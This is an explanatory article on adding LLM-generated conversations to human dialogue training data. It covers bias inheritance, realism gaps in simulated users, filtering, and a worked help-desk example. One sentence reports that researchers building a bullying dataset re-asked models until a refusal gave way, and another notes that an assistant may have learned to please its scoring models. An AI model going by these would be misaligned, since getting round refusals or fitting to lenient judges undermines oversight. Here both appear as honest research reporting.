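# Adding LLM-Generated Conversations to Human Dialogue Datasets: Bias, Harmful Content and Filtering

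## What generated conversations are and why datasets need them

A dialogue model, or chatbot, is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current ones use a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, and developers train them on example conversations to teach them how to reply. A generated conversation is an example in which a language model wrote one or both sides. Adding such examples to a dataset of human conversations before training is called augmentation. Developers do it because human conversations are hard to obtain and generated ones cost very little. However, generated text reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it. These can include prejudices about groups of people and, at times, sexual, hateful or violent content, and a chatbot trained on the text can learn them.

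### How a dialogue model learns from conversations

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of general text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no settled way of answering a person. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for an open model from the chip company NVIDIA. The fine-tuning data ranges from mathematics to role-play and conversations of several turns, and the model performed best after about one and a half passes over it.

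For fine-tuning, a conversation becomes one long string of text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The model reads the string up to a reply and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, so that the reply in the dataset becomes more probable. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, who compare human and generated training data at equal cost, write the quantity to minimise as

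L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the reply in the dataset, π_θ(y | x) is the model's probability for that reply, and E is the average over all examples. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the least likely replies add the most. The formula has no term for whether a reply is true, fair or decent.

Developers often compute this loss only on the assistant's messages. *TrajLong* (2026), a paper on models for long tasks, masks the user's messages during training, so the model reads them as context but isn't trained to produce them. A model trained this way on generated conversations learns how to respond to insults from the user, but learns to insult if the assistant's replies contain insults.

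### Why human conversations are scarce

Almost no everyday conversation is available as data. Kim, Hessel and colleagues observe in *SODA* (2022), which presents a large generated dataset of social chat, that everyday speech goes unrecorded and that privacy and law restrict the use of text messages. A team that has real dialogues needs ethical approval, informed consent and data-protection procedures before it can share them, according to Roller, Czehmann and colleagues in *DialogPII* (2026). Masking every direct identifier may not be enough, because financial customers' conversations can still disclose investments, planned transactions and debts, according to *DiRAFT* (2026). Medical consultations about sexually transmitted infections, the subject of *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026), may not even be sent to an outside company for processing.

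An older solution was to pay people to talk. For PersonaChat, the dataset from *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), researchers paired workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to chat. Each worker played a character described in at least five short sentences, such as "I work nights and keep bees." This produced 10,907 dialogues. Datasets on harder subjects tend to be smaller. ESConv, a crowdsourced set of emotional-support conversations, has only 1,300 because each one runs to about 30 messages and the workers needed training, as Zheng, Sabour and colleagues explain in *AugESC* (2022). For another standard dataset, *DailyDialog* (2017), Li, Su and colleagues collected 13,118 existing dialogues from websites where learners of English practise conversation, so its language is more formal than that of social media.

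Banerjee and colleagues report that a human example costs about $1.30 and a generated one about one cent. Each example is a short conversation with two candidate replies and a judgment of which is better. They estimated the human figure by dividing what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers (at least $60,000) by the number of examples. Their source model had only 8 billion parameters, and a larger one would narrow the gap.

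The shortage of human conversations mainly affects university groups, smaller firms and anyone working in a specialised or confidential field. Companies with hundreds of millions of users have plenty of conversations, and the largest developers appear to use them for training. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default.

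### Four kinds of augmentation

The source model is the model that writes the generated text, and the trained model is the dialogue model that learns from the finished dataset. Many papers use the terms "teacher" and "student" instead. The same model can fill both roles when developers fine-tune it on text it wrote.

Dataset builders can use a source model in four ways, which one human exchange can illustrate. A customer writes, "The kettle came with a cracked lid." The agent answers, "Sorry about that, I'll post you a new one today."

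In rewriting, the source model rewords what people wrote. The customer now says, "My new kettle has a crack in its lid," and the agent says, "I apologise. A replacement will go out this afternoon." *Comparing Data Augmentation Methods for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2024) used ChatGPT to produce two paraphrases of a message, and the researchers picked one at random, provided it still contained the details the system has to track. Customer-service developers also rewrite automated replies. In *CARE* (2026), a model rewords an automated agent's formulaic replies, using human support chats as a guide to tone and keeping the business facts and actions fixed. Rewriting adds variety of wording but no new situations, and even that variety can be limited. *PEER* (2025), on emotional-support dialogue, reports that rewritten conversations tended to converge on one style, probably the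 source model's own, and that plain rewriting did not make the trained model more accurate.

To continue a conversation, the source model takes an opening written by a person and writes the rest. After the message about the lid, it might write "Could you send me a photo?" for the agent and "Sure, here it is." for the customer. Zheng and colleagues extended ESConv this way. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on 100 of its conversations and then gave it 8,950 opening posts from another dataset, in which people describe something that troubles them. Ten passes over the posts produced 89,500 texts. Filtering these with simple rules on length, completeness and balance between the speakers left about 65,000, roughly fifty times the size of the original set. The human openings also widened the range of topics. Much of ESConv, which dates from 2020 and 2021, is about the pandemic, whereas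 the new conversations deal with cars, dogs, neighbours and money.

A source model can also write both sides. From the instruction "a customer wants to return a gift", it might produce "Can I return this toaster without a receipt?" and "Yes, the order number on the box is enough." One model may write the whole script in a single pass, or two models may take turns, with one acting as a simulated user. Among the ten counselling datasets in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a single model wrote CACTUS from intake forms and therapy plans, while separate counsellor and patient models wrote SimPsyDial. Source models tend to repeat themselves when their input doesn't vary, so developers usually vary the prompt. For example, Banerjee and colleagues drew a random persona from a large public collection for each opening message.

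Logging records real people talking to a chatbot. A customer types "lid cracked, what now", the chatbot answers "I'm sorry to hear that! I can arrange a replacement," and the developer keeps the record. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them collect the transcripts, and gathered a million conversations. A later release has 4.8 million, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only those from before September 2024, because later traffic has huge spikes that do not look like people conversing. The logs show how real users write, including when they ask for things that a developer would rather keep out.

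A dataset can combine these kinds. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, the developers took prompts from WildChat users and replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. Terms also vary between papers. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (Soudani, Petcu and colleagues, 2026) uses "augmentation" only for changes to existing conversations and calls entirely new ones "generation", but "augmentation" is also commonly used for anything generated that a developer adds to human data.

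### From crowdsourcing to routine use

Until about 2021, crowdworkers usually wrote new dialogue datasets, which held a few thousand or tens of thousands of conversations. Generated datasets appeared in 2022 with AugESC (65,000 conversations) and SODA (1.5 million). In 2023 came UltraChat, also with 1.5 million, and Baize, made by having ChatGPT talk to itself; *DialogueForge* (2025) lists them as the models for later work. By mid-2024 generating data was common practice. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 29 practitioners and responsible-AI experts from 14 organisations and found generated data at nearly every stage of development, with most of the checking done by eye. The practice remains common because it can fill a particular gap quickly. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in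 *TurnWise*, fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 on 10,000 extra conversations in which a model had written the additional user turns. They compared its replies late in a conversation with its own replies to the same request asked alone. The later replies won 30% of these comparisons before the training and 43% after it. The same training lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 81 to 77.

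### Bias and harmful content

Social bias is a systematic difference in how groups of people are portrayed or treated. The survey *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) traces such differences to historical and structural inequalities of power. It separates harms of representation, such as stereotypes and derogatory language, from harms of allocation, which affect who gets a job or a loan. Harmful content is a broader label for text that a developer does not want the trained model to produce, mainly sexual, hateful or violent text. Explicit material means sexually explicit text, which developers may want in a fiction app for adults but not in a retailer's help desk. Searching for obscene words will not find bias in a polite conversation.

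Discussions of bias in generated data often confuse bias in the text, bias inheritance and amplification. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent in a batch of generated conversations demands proof of purchase from customers with Arabic names 10 percentage points more often than from customers with English names. That is bias in the text, and it exists whether or not anyone trains on it. Suppose also that a model has a gap of 4 points before it is fine-tuned on these conversations. If the gap is still 4 points afterwards, the model has inherited nothing. If it is 8, some of the text's bias has passed into the model, which is bias inheritance. If it is 15, the model is more biased than its training data, which is amplification.

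A gap of 8 points is larger than the model's starting gap but smaller than the gap in the data, so the word "amplification" needs a stated comparison. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared an image-labelling model with its training data. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training pictures of cooking and in 84% of the trained model's predictions. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines bias inheritance to include amplification, which makes it harder to tell from the term alone whether a model copied a bias or strengthened it.

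Even a comparison with the starting model can mislead without a control trained on human text. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a very small model on professional biographies and scored how unequally it recognised the professions of men and women. The score rose from 10.3 to 13.2 after training on biographies written by people, then to 15.8 after one round of training on the model's own generated text and 20.4 after four. Only the rise above 13.2 can therefore be due to the generated text. With a different prompting method, the score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth, but by then the model had become noticeably worse at recognising professions overall.

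### An invented case: 8,000 customer-service conversations

A team at a hypothetical appliance retailer wants a chatbot for its help desk. It has 8,000 conversations between customers and human agents, with names and addresses removed. Most are about late deliveries and returns. A few dozen concern dangerous faults, such as a smell of gas from a new cooker, and the team wants the chatbot to handle those especially well. It is considering adding generated conversations to the dataset.

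Real projects have started with far fewer human conversations than the retailer has. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a dataset of insurance phone calls, combines 50 real transcripts with 1,000 generated calls. The health system that supplied the transcripts reviewed them before release. Such a mixture is usually measured by its generated share, γ, the number of generated conversations divided by the total. For INSURE-Dial it is about 0.95. The retailer would reach 0.2 by adding 2,000 generated conversations and 0.5 by adding 8,000. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues give, 8,000 generated examples would cost around $80 and 8,000 human ones more than $10,000, so cost is unlikely to limit how many the team generates.

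Choosing among the four kinds is harder. Rewriting and continuing both require giving the source model customers' own words, so if the model runs on another company's servers, the team has to send its logs there. Writing both sides can be done without the logs, but then the source model has no information about how this retailer's customers write or what its agents may promise. Logging would give the team real customers' messages, but only once it has a chatbot for them to talk to.

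## Deciding whether to add generated conversations

Because generated conversations are cheap to produce, the decision to use them depends mainly on whether a source model can supply what the human data lacks without adding too much unwanted content.

### The case for adding them

A set of human conversations covers whatever people happened to talk about. The appliance retailer has only a few dozen conversations about dangerous faults and gets new ones slowly. A source model can write a hundred in a few minutes, varying the appliance, the time of day and how frightened the customer is. Generated conversations can also be well written. Human raters found SODA's more natural than crowdsourced ones.

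*Weakly Supervised Data Augmentation Through Prompting for Dialogue Understanding* (Chen, Papangelis and colleagues, 2022) tested an early form of this idea on DailyDialog. The researchers had a 6-billion-parameter model write a new last message for a conversation, expressing a chosen emotion, and then trained a classifier to recognise emotions from both human and generated messages. With a tenth of the human conversations plus generated messages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.686, compared with 0.641 for the best earlier result, which used all the human conversations. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.) The earlier result came from a different classifier, so the generated messages may not explain all of the improvement. Scores also fell when the researchers added too many generated messages.

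Because the customers are invented, a team can also pass the conversations to a contractor or publish them without violating anyone's privacy, as long as the prompts contain no real customer's words. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) mention in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that a half-trained assistant can also practise on simulated users without risk to anyone.

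Researchers cannot ethically collect many real conversations on some subjects, such as bullying among children. The messages are private, the people in them are minors, and reading them for hours can distress the workers who label them. *SynBullying* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2025) used role-play even for its human comparison set, ten long group chats in which teenagers played bully, victim and supporters. The researchers gave the same four scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, and each model wrote 40 group chats among eleven invented teenagers. When a model refused, the researchers repeated the request until it complied.

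They then trained a small classifier to spot harmful messages and tested it on the teenagers' chats. It had an F1 of 68.2 out of 100 when trained on the other human chats alone, and between 49.0 and 53.4 when trained only on generated chats. With both, it scored 65.8, 67.7 or 68.7, depending on which model generated the chats. So 40 generated chats could not replace nine human ones, and adding them made almost no difference. The half-point gain from Llama's data could easily be chance, since there were only ten chats to test on.

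Violence against women presents the same difficulty, since confidentiality and the law prevent researchers from releasing victims' messages on any scale. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 6,171 dialogues in 200 scenarios without using any such messages. They started from invented personas, British crime definitions and victim statistics, and patterns of abuse found in published reviews of domestic homicides. GPT-5.2 turned each scenario into a timeline of events and wrote the messages around each event. Another model then made some of the abuser's messages harsher as the abuse escalated. The women who rated a shared sample gave these dialogues an average of 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.28 for dialogues that GPT-5.2 wrote directly from a prompt.

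Training on ConVAWG again brought no clear benefit for detecting abuse in human-written text. A detector trained on ConVAWG and then on 500 examples from an existing dataset of manipulative dialogue did no better on that dataset than one trained on the 500 examples alone. The first detector did do much better on ConVAWG's own dialogues. ConVAWG's scenarios also follow British law and case reviews, so they may fit other countries poorly. Still, both projects give other researchers a dataset on subjects where they would otherwise have had almost nothing. Lyu and colleagues release theirs only under an agreement that forbids, among other things, training systems meant mainly to produce abuse.

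Generating conversations doesn't entirely spare people from reading abuse, because someone should still check the text. Six women rated the ConVAWG dialogues. Kazemi and colleagues instead had GPT-4o label their generated messages, after finding that its labels for the teenagers' chats agreed with human labels nearly as well as human labellers agree with each other. They did not repeat that comparison on the generated chats, some of which GPT-4o had written itself.

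Human data also has serious faults. In the later release of WildChat, the curators removed 1.54 million of about 4.7 million conversations as toxic. Crowdworkers paid to chat are not typical customers, and a help desk's logs preserve any unequal treatment by its agents. Training on human text alone increased the model's bias in the biographies experiment by Proskurina and colleagues. A team should therefore compare generated conversations with the human ones it can get, which may be scarce, outdated or rude.

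### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the retailer's situation. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and shopping requests from a simulated customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, and more often with most general-purpose models as the customer, up to 77.8%.

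Simulated customers are easier to serve than human ones. When playing customers, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers often give a full name, email address and order number at the start, while a person might write only that they need help with a return. Simulated customers also accuse the agent less and change their approach more readily. The people in this study were acting from written instructions, so real customers may differ from simulated ones even more.

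The same habits appear in conversational search, where a system answers a series of related questions. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared real and simulated users of these systems and found that real messages averaged 12.8 words and simulated ones 37.5. Real users leave out what the conversation has already made clear, while the simulator writes complete, courteous requests. The simulator's requests made the search systems look better than they were. On turns where real users' queries found no relevant passage, a prompted simulator's queries found one 57% of the time.

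Generated conversations also lose variety, which these averages don't show. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) grouped WildChat conversations by user behavior, such as how fully users specified a request or how they reacted to an answer. It then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest general-purpose model, differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. Larger models were not reliably closer. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Mixing two simulators that behave differently came closer to real users than using either alone, which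 is an easy improvement for anyone who generates both sides of a conversation.

In two studies, prompting a model to write like a real customer did not make its messages much more realistic overall. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried brief instructions, examples of real messages and a program that repeatedly revised the prompt. They then trained a classifier to tell real from simulated messages. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The default simulator gave an AUC of 0.88, and no prompt brought it below 0.85. Fine-tuning a much smaller model on real messages brought it to 0.45, and the classifier could no longer tell the two apart. Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their own findings. It brought some of the simulator's habits closer to people's, but the overall similarity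 score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. That trial covered only 50 tasks, and a better prompt may exist.

Fine-tuned simulators have weaknesses too. UserLM-8b, a model trained on the users' side of WildChat, came closest of all to real users on the writing tasks that Mehri and colleagues took from WildChat, though some of those conversations may have been in its training data. In the customer-service tasks, it scored only 62.0 out of 100, below most general-purpose models, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following detailed instructions. A simulator probably has to be trained on messages from people in the same kind of conversation. If so, the retailer would need to fine-tune one on its own customers' messages, and it is unclear whether 8,000 conversations are enough.

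For a chatbot trained on such conversations, the missing material matters more than the excess politeness. If every customer supplies the order number unasked and none objects to a wrong answer, the training data contains no examples of asking for the number or recovering from a mistake.

### Biases and hurtful text from the source model

The main worry about adding generated conversations is that a model trained on much of the internet can produce hurtful text, which ends up in the augmented dataset unless someone checks. Chen and colleagues raised this in the ethics appendix of their 2022 study. They considered it a bigger danger for chatbots than for their own emotion classifier, because a chatbot might repeat the text to a user. They were less certain about bias. Text from a model trained on other material might dilute the prejudices of a small human dataset, but a model that only continues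 existing conversations might reinforce them.

Bias can enter a generated conversation when the model invents the speakers. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, asked eight language models to invent people for group chats and sorted these people by occupation. Professionals, such as engineers and teachers, are 10.4% of the world's workers but were between 26.6% and 62.2% of the invented people. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations, such as cleaning, are 40.2% of the world's workers but were between 0.7% and 6.4% of the invented people. Professionals also account for about half of all mentions of occupations in Google's book collection, so the models may be reproducing what people write about. The world's workforce is a poor standard for one shop's customers, so the retailer would do better to compare the invented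 customers with its real ones.

The simulated speakers also agreed with one another too much. Their chats were more positive than human ones, with fewer words of disagreement and more repetition of the first topic. The human chats came from PersonaChat and a similar crowdsourced set, where people are mostly friendly. The gap would probably be larger if the human chats were complaints to a retailer.

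The choice of source model can also make the generated chats in a bullying dataset kinder or crueller than real ones. In SynBullying, a toxicity classifier flagged 19.21% of the messages in the teenagers' chats, compared with 1.95% of GPT-4o's messages, 15.42% of Llama's and 39.80% of Grok's, although all three models had the same scenarios. The victim's supporters also sent 43% of the messages in GPT-4o's chats, compared with 29% in the human chats.

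Human agents have prejudices too, but a help desk's logs come from many agents, who don't all share the same prejudices. If one source model generates 8,000 conversations, the same bias can appear in all of them. Using several source models reduces this risk if the models differ. However, a developer can revise a prompt and generate the conversations again, which isn't possible with recorded phone calls.

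### A test with real users

Unrealistic conversations could still be useful for training. Suh and colleagues tested this for simulated users by training copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changing only the simulated user each copy was trained with. All the simulated users came from one 14-billion-parameter model.

In the simplest version, the model played a user based on a short summary of what a real WildChat user had wanted. In another, the model started with that user's opening message and invented the rest. In a third, it also adopted a manner, such as impatience or careless typing. For the last version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the user messages in about 270,000 WildChat conversations.

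The assistant was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the successful ones more likely. It talked with the simulated user for up to five exchanges. Two other language models then read the whole conversation and the summary of what the user wanted, and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

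To see whether people could tell the difference, the researchers recruited 283 participants online and randomly assigned each a writing task, such as a blog post or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list, then worked on the piece for at least five turns with two assistants side by side, picking the better reply each time. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance (95% confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing user.

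The researchers also ran WildBench, a test built from 1,024 real conversations, on which every trained assistant beat the untrained one.

| What the assistant practised with | Wins over the untrained assistant on WildBench | Wins over the untrained assistant with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 59.9% | not tried |
| Role-playing model, real opening message and varied manners | 61.3% | not tried |
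| Model fine-tuned on real user messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Real conversations, no simulated user | 67.9% | not tried |

WildBench is less demanding than the study with people. The assistant receives a real conversation up to the user's last message and writes one reply, which language models check against a list of requirements. It never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies, whereas in the study with people, a poor answer in the second turn could spoil the third. WildBench also covers many subjects, while the participants only did writing tasks.

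The choice of judge may matter as well. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user scored 88.5 out of 100 with that user and 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, which suggests that it had partly learned to suit one undemanding simulated user. The untrained assistant scored only 60.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, so training had still raised the language models' scores by 12 points. The participants, however, saw no improvement. The two models that gave these scores had also rewarded the assistant during training, so it may have learned to produce responses that they score highly.

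The two tests also disagree less than they seem to. For the simplest role-playing user, the confidence intervals from WildBench and from the participants overlap, so the true effect could be a small gain in both. The larger WildBench gains came from the two improved versions, which no participant tried. The study therefore shows that the most common kind of role-playing user helped people little or not at all on writing tasks. It doesn't show whether real opening messages and varied manners would have helped them.

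A larger simulator helped only when it was trained on data from real users. On WildBench, a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%, but a newer role-playing model of the same size brought no significant gain over the 14-billion-parameter one.

The last row of the table is the most useful for a team that already has human conversations. In that row, the assistant replied to real WildChat conversations without a simulated user, and the same two models scored each reply. On WildBench, this method beat all three role-playing versions and did about as well as the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours this method because it also uses single replies to real conversations. In longer simulated conversations, the fine-tuned simulator led by only 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

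All of this concerns reinforcement learning with simulated users, whereas the retailer is considering fine-tuning on a fixed set of generated dialogues. In the experiment, the assistant wrote its own replies and learned from scores, so the simulated user was the only generated part of the conversation. In a fixed dataset, the source model usually writes the assistant's replies too, and the trained model copies them. Good replies from a stronger model could make up for unrealistic customers, and bad ones could do harm that this experiment could not detect. Graf and colleagues did improve a model's later replies by fine-tuning on invented user turns, so invented users can clearly be useful in fine-tuning.

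### A decision procedure for the appliance retailer

The retailer should begin by finding out what its human data lacks. It can sort the 8,000 conversations by subject, train a first chatbot on most of them and see where it fails on the rest. If the chatbot handles deliveries and returns well, more conversations on those subjects, from any source, would add little. But if only 40 conversations are about dangerous faults, nearly all of them about gas cookers and none about a smoking tumble dryer or a fridge that gives shocks, the data has a real gap. Before generating anything, the team should set aside half of the 40 for testing, so that it can judge the result on human conversations.

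Whether a model can supply what is missing depends on the part of the conversation. A source model is good at inventing situations, such as a dryer that starts smoking at night while the customer's children are asleep. It is poor at sounding like the customer, who may type only "smell gas what do i do". Giving it real opening messages helps, if the retailer can run the model on its own computers. The agent's answers are the hardest part to generate, because a model may know the general advice on gas leaks but not whom this retailer's agents must call.

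The agent's side also needs the most checking, because the chatbot learns to produce it and may repeat a wrong safety instruction. An oddly polite customer only makes the training less realistic. The team could have its safety staff write a few approved answers and let the source model fit them to many situations. To check the customer's side, it could mix generated opening messages with real ones and ask experienced agents to pick out the fakes. If they can do so at a glance, the prompts need improvement, or the team needs more real messages.

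The amount of checking needed depends on the harm an error would do. A wrong delivery date annoys a customer, so reading a sample of the generated conversations is probably enough. But telling someone who smells gas to try the ignition again could kill people, so a qualified person should read every generated conversation about dangerous faults before it is used for training. At three minutes each, 200 conversations take ten hours. If the team doesn't have time to read them all, it should generate fewer. It should also consider whether the chatbot needs to discuss gas leaks at all, since a fixed safety message and an immediate transfer to a human agent may be safer than any trained reply.

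Collecting more human data is better when the gap concerns how people behave, when the team needs only a few examples, or when nobody available can tell a good generated conversation from a bad one. Angry customers are an example of the first case, because simulated ones give in so easily. The retailer could ask pairs of employees to act out complaints and emergencies. A hundred ten-minute conversations would take about 33 hours of staff time, which is expensive compared with a dollar's worth of generated text but cheap compared with an accident. The studies with role-playing participants show that acted conversations have limits too, but the people in them still interrupt, misunderstand and forget to give the order number.

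On these assumptions, the retailer would generate nothing about deliveries or returns. It would add perhaps 200 generated and checked conversations about dangerous faults and 100 that its employees acted out, for a generated share of about 0.02. It would then train one chatbot with the generated conversations and one without, and compare them on the 20 human conversations it had set aside. Twenty is too few to reveal a small improvement, so the safety staff should read the replies themselves. If they can't see a clear benefit, the team should leave the generated conversations out.

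## Generating the conversations: source model, situations and personas

To generate conversations, a team chooses a source model, the situations, the speakers and how much randomness to allow, and then decides which conversations to keep. Each of these choices can introduce bias.

Teams usually choose a source model for its price, its quality and terms of use that allow training on its output. The choice also affects the content. In SynBullying, for example, Grok 2 wrote far more toxic chats than GPT-4o. But the source model only affects what the prompt leaves open, so much of the content depends on the rest of the generation setup.

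### From a fact to a dialogue

SODA, a 2022 dataset of social chats, is a good example because Kim and colleagues describe every step of making it, although its source model, GPT-3.5, is long out of date. Their main difficulty was getting varied conversations. When they only asked GPT-3.5 for a long conversation between two people, raters found the results about as natural as SODA's dialogues but duller and vaguer.

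Each SODA dialogue starts from a different fact about social life, taken from Atomic10x, a large database of statements that each link two events. According to one, a person who "moves a step closer to the goal" first needs "to take the first step". A program turned this statement into two plain sentences and gave the person a common American first name, Madeleine.

GPT-3.5 then rewrote the sentences as a short story, in which Madeleine gets closer to her goal with the help of her coach's encouraging words. The researchers gave it the story and an unfinished sentence about who Madeleine was talking to, and it filled in "her coach". Finally, it wrote the dialogue, in which Madeleine worries that she isn't training hard enough, the coach tells her she has come a long way, and they agree to meet at practice the next day.

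The original fact doesn't mention a woman, a coach or a sport. The name suggested a woman, and GPT-3.5 added the coach and the sport. If GPT-3.5 tended to give women coaches and men business partners, the pattern would run through the whole dataset, but nobody would notice it from one dialogue. The facts come from Atomic10x, which earlier researchers had generated with a language model, so they aren't an independent record of social life either. Kim and colleagues also left out facts about physical objects, so the dialogues are mostly about topics like friendship, family, school and work.

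The appliance retailer could write its own starting facts from its product manuals and its few dozen real conversations about dangerous faults. A line such as "tumble dryer, burning smell, fourth-floor flat" specifies the danger and the place but not the customer, so the source model will invent one.

### How randomness affects bias

A setting called temperature, T, changes the probability p of each possible next token before the program draws one:

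q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here q_i is the new probability of token i, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens more likely, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely token.

A low temperature can exaggerate a source model's slight tendency until it appears in every conversation. Suppose a model is continuing a story about a customer with a broken washing machine, and at a temperature of 1 it gives "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" 0.4. The probability of "she" rises to 0.61 at a temperature of 0.9 and to 0.69 at 0.5. At 0, the model always chooses "she".

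Kim and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9 for the stories and dialogues but 0 for naming the second speaker, so each story got the most likely partner. They also excluded the least likely tokens, up to 5% of the total probability, which can remove rare possibilities altogether. A temperature above 1 would even out the probabilities, but it would also produce more nonsense. It is more reliable to have a program draw the customer's sex, age and household at random, in the proportions the team wants, and write them into the prompt.

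### From 2.2 million conversations to 1,486,896

Kim and colleagues generated about 2.2 million conversations and removed nearly a third of them, mostly because of problems with their form. Some conversations had more than two speakers (11.3%), contained errors such as repetition or missing speaker labels (6.3%), or had fewer than four or more than twenty turns (5.7%). Others had a non-human speaker, such as a dog or a broomstick (5.6%).

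The researchers then discarded any dialogue flagged by either of two safety tools. Canary, a model that detects situations where someone should intervene, flagged 4.3%, usually because of crimes or emergencies. Rewire, an online service for detecting toxic text, flagged about 1% as violent, hateful or sexually explicit. The retailer couldn't copy the Canary step, because it would probably remove the conversations about gas leaks and smoking dryers that the team wants to add.

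As a last check, they asked GPT-3.5 whether each conversation contained the event it had started from, and removed the roughly 5% that failed. GPT-3.5 was not a good judge of this. In a test on 100 conversations, it was right 97% of the time when it answered yes, but human labellers found the event in 97 of the 100, so accepting every conversation would have been right just as often. The published scores imply that GPT-3.5 accepted all three conversations that lacked the event and rejected three that had it. After all the filtering, 1,486,896 conversations remained, or 68.9%.

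The researchers then had crowdworkers compare 300 SODA dialogues with 300 from DailyDialog and 300 from BlendedSkillTalk, a crowdsourced set of chats that mix personal details, empathy and general knowledge. The crowdworkers preferred SODA for natural flow, consistency, specificity and overall quality. The differences were all significant except the one between SODA and BlendedSkillTalk in how closely replies followed from earlier turns. The raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither human dataset records ordinary talk, so SODA may read better than both and still be unlike real conversation.

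SODA also worked well as training data. Kim and colleagues trained COSMO, a model with 3 billion parameters, on SODA and a smaller dataset in which one speaker gently objects to harmful remarks. Judges then compared COSMO's replies with other replies in conversations from DailyDialog, which was not part of COSMO's training data. They preferred COSMO's reply to that of BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot of the same size, 72% of the time. They preferred it to the reply of Vicuna, a model with more than twice as many parameters, 58% of the time, and to the original human-written reply 55% of the time.

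A larger, 11-billion-parameter COSMO tied overall with the ChatGPT of December 2022 on SODA's own conversations. Judges found COSMO more natural in 61% of comparisons and ChatGPT more specific in 70%. The tests measured only reply quality, so they don't show whether COSMO treated groups of people differently.

### What changing the names corrects

As one step against bias, Kim and colleagues used a program to replace every name in the finished conversations with a random one from the 10,000 most common names among US social security applicants from 1990 to 2021. These names cover 95% of the applicants.

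Suppose a source model makes the retailer's agent ask for proof of purchase more often when the customer's name is Fatima than when it is Emily. Randomly replacing the names makes the demand appear equally often with both, so a chatbot can't learn to connect it with either, but the total number of demands stays the same.

Changing the names leaves the rest of the conversation as the source model wrote it, including the roles, topics and manner of speech. If the model gave a customer named Fatima halting English and a suspicious agent, renaming her Emily changes neither, and a chatbot trained on the conversation can still learn to distrust customers who write that way. Similarly, renaming a couple doesn't change a conversation in which the wife has to ask her husband how the boiler works.

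Pronouns also seem to stay unchanged. In two of the dialogues that Kim and colleagues print, the stories use "she" for Jabriel, who looks after people's pets, and Yamir, an overworked student. Both names usually belong to men, so the program probably changed the names after the stories were written.

Varied names in the prompt produce a varied cast, but the source model's associations with those names can also influence the conversation. To prevent this, a team has to replace the names after the text is finished. To test for this influence, the team can generate the same situation many times, changing only the name in the prompt, and compare the results before replacing any names.

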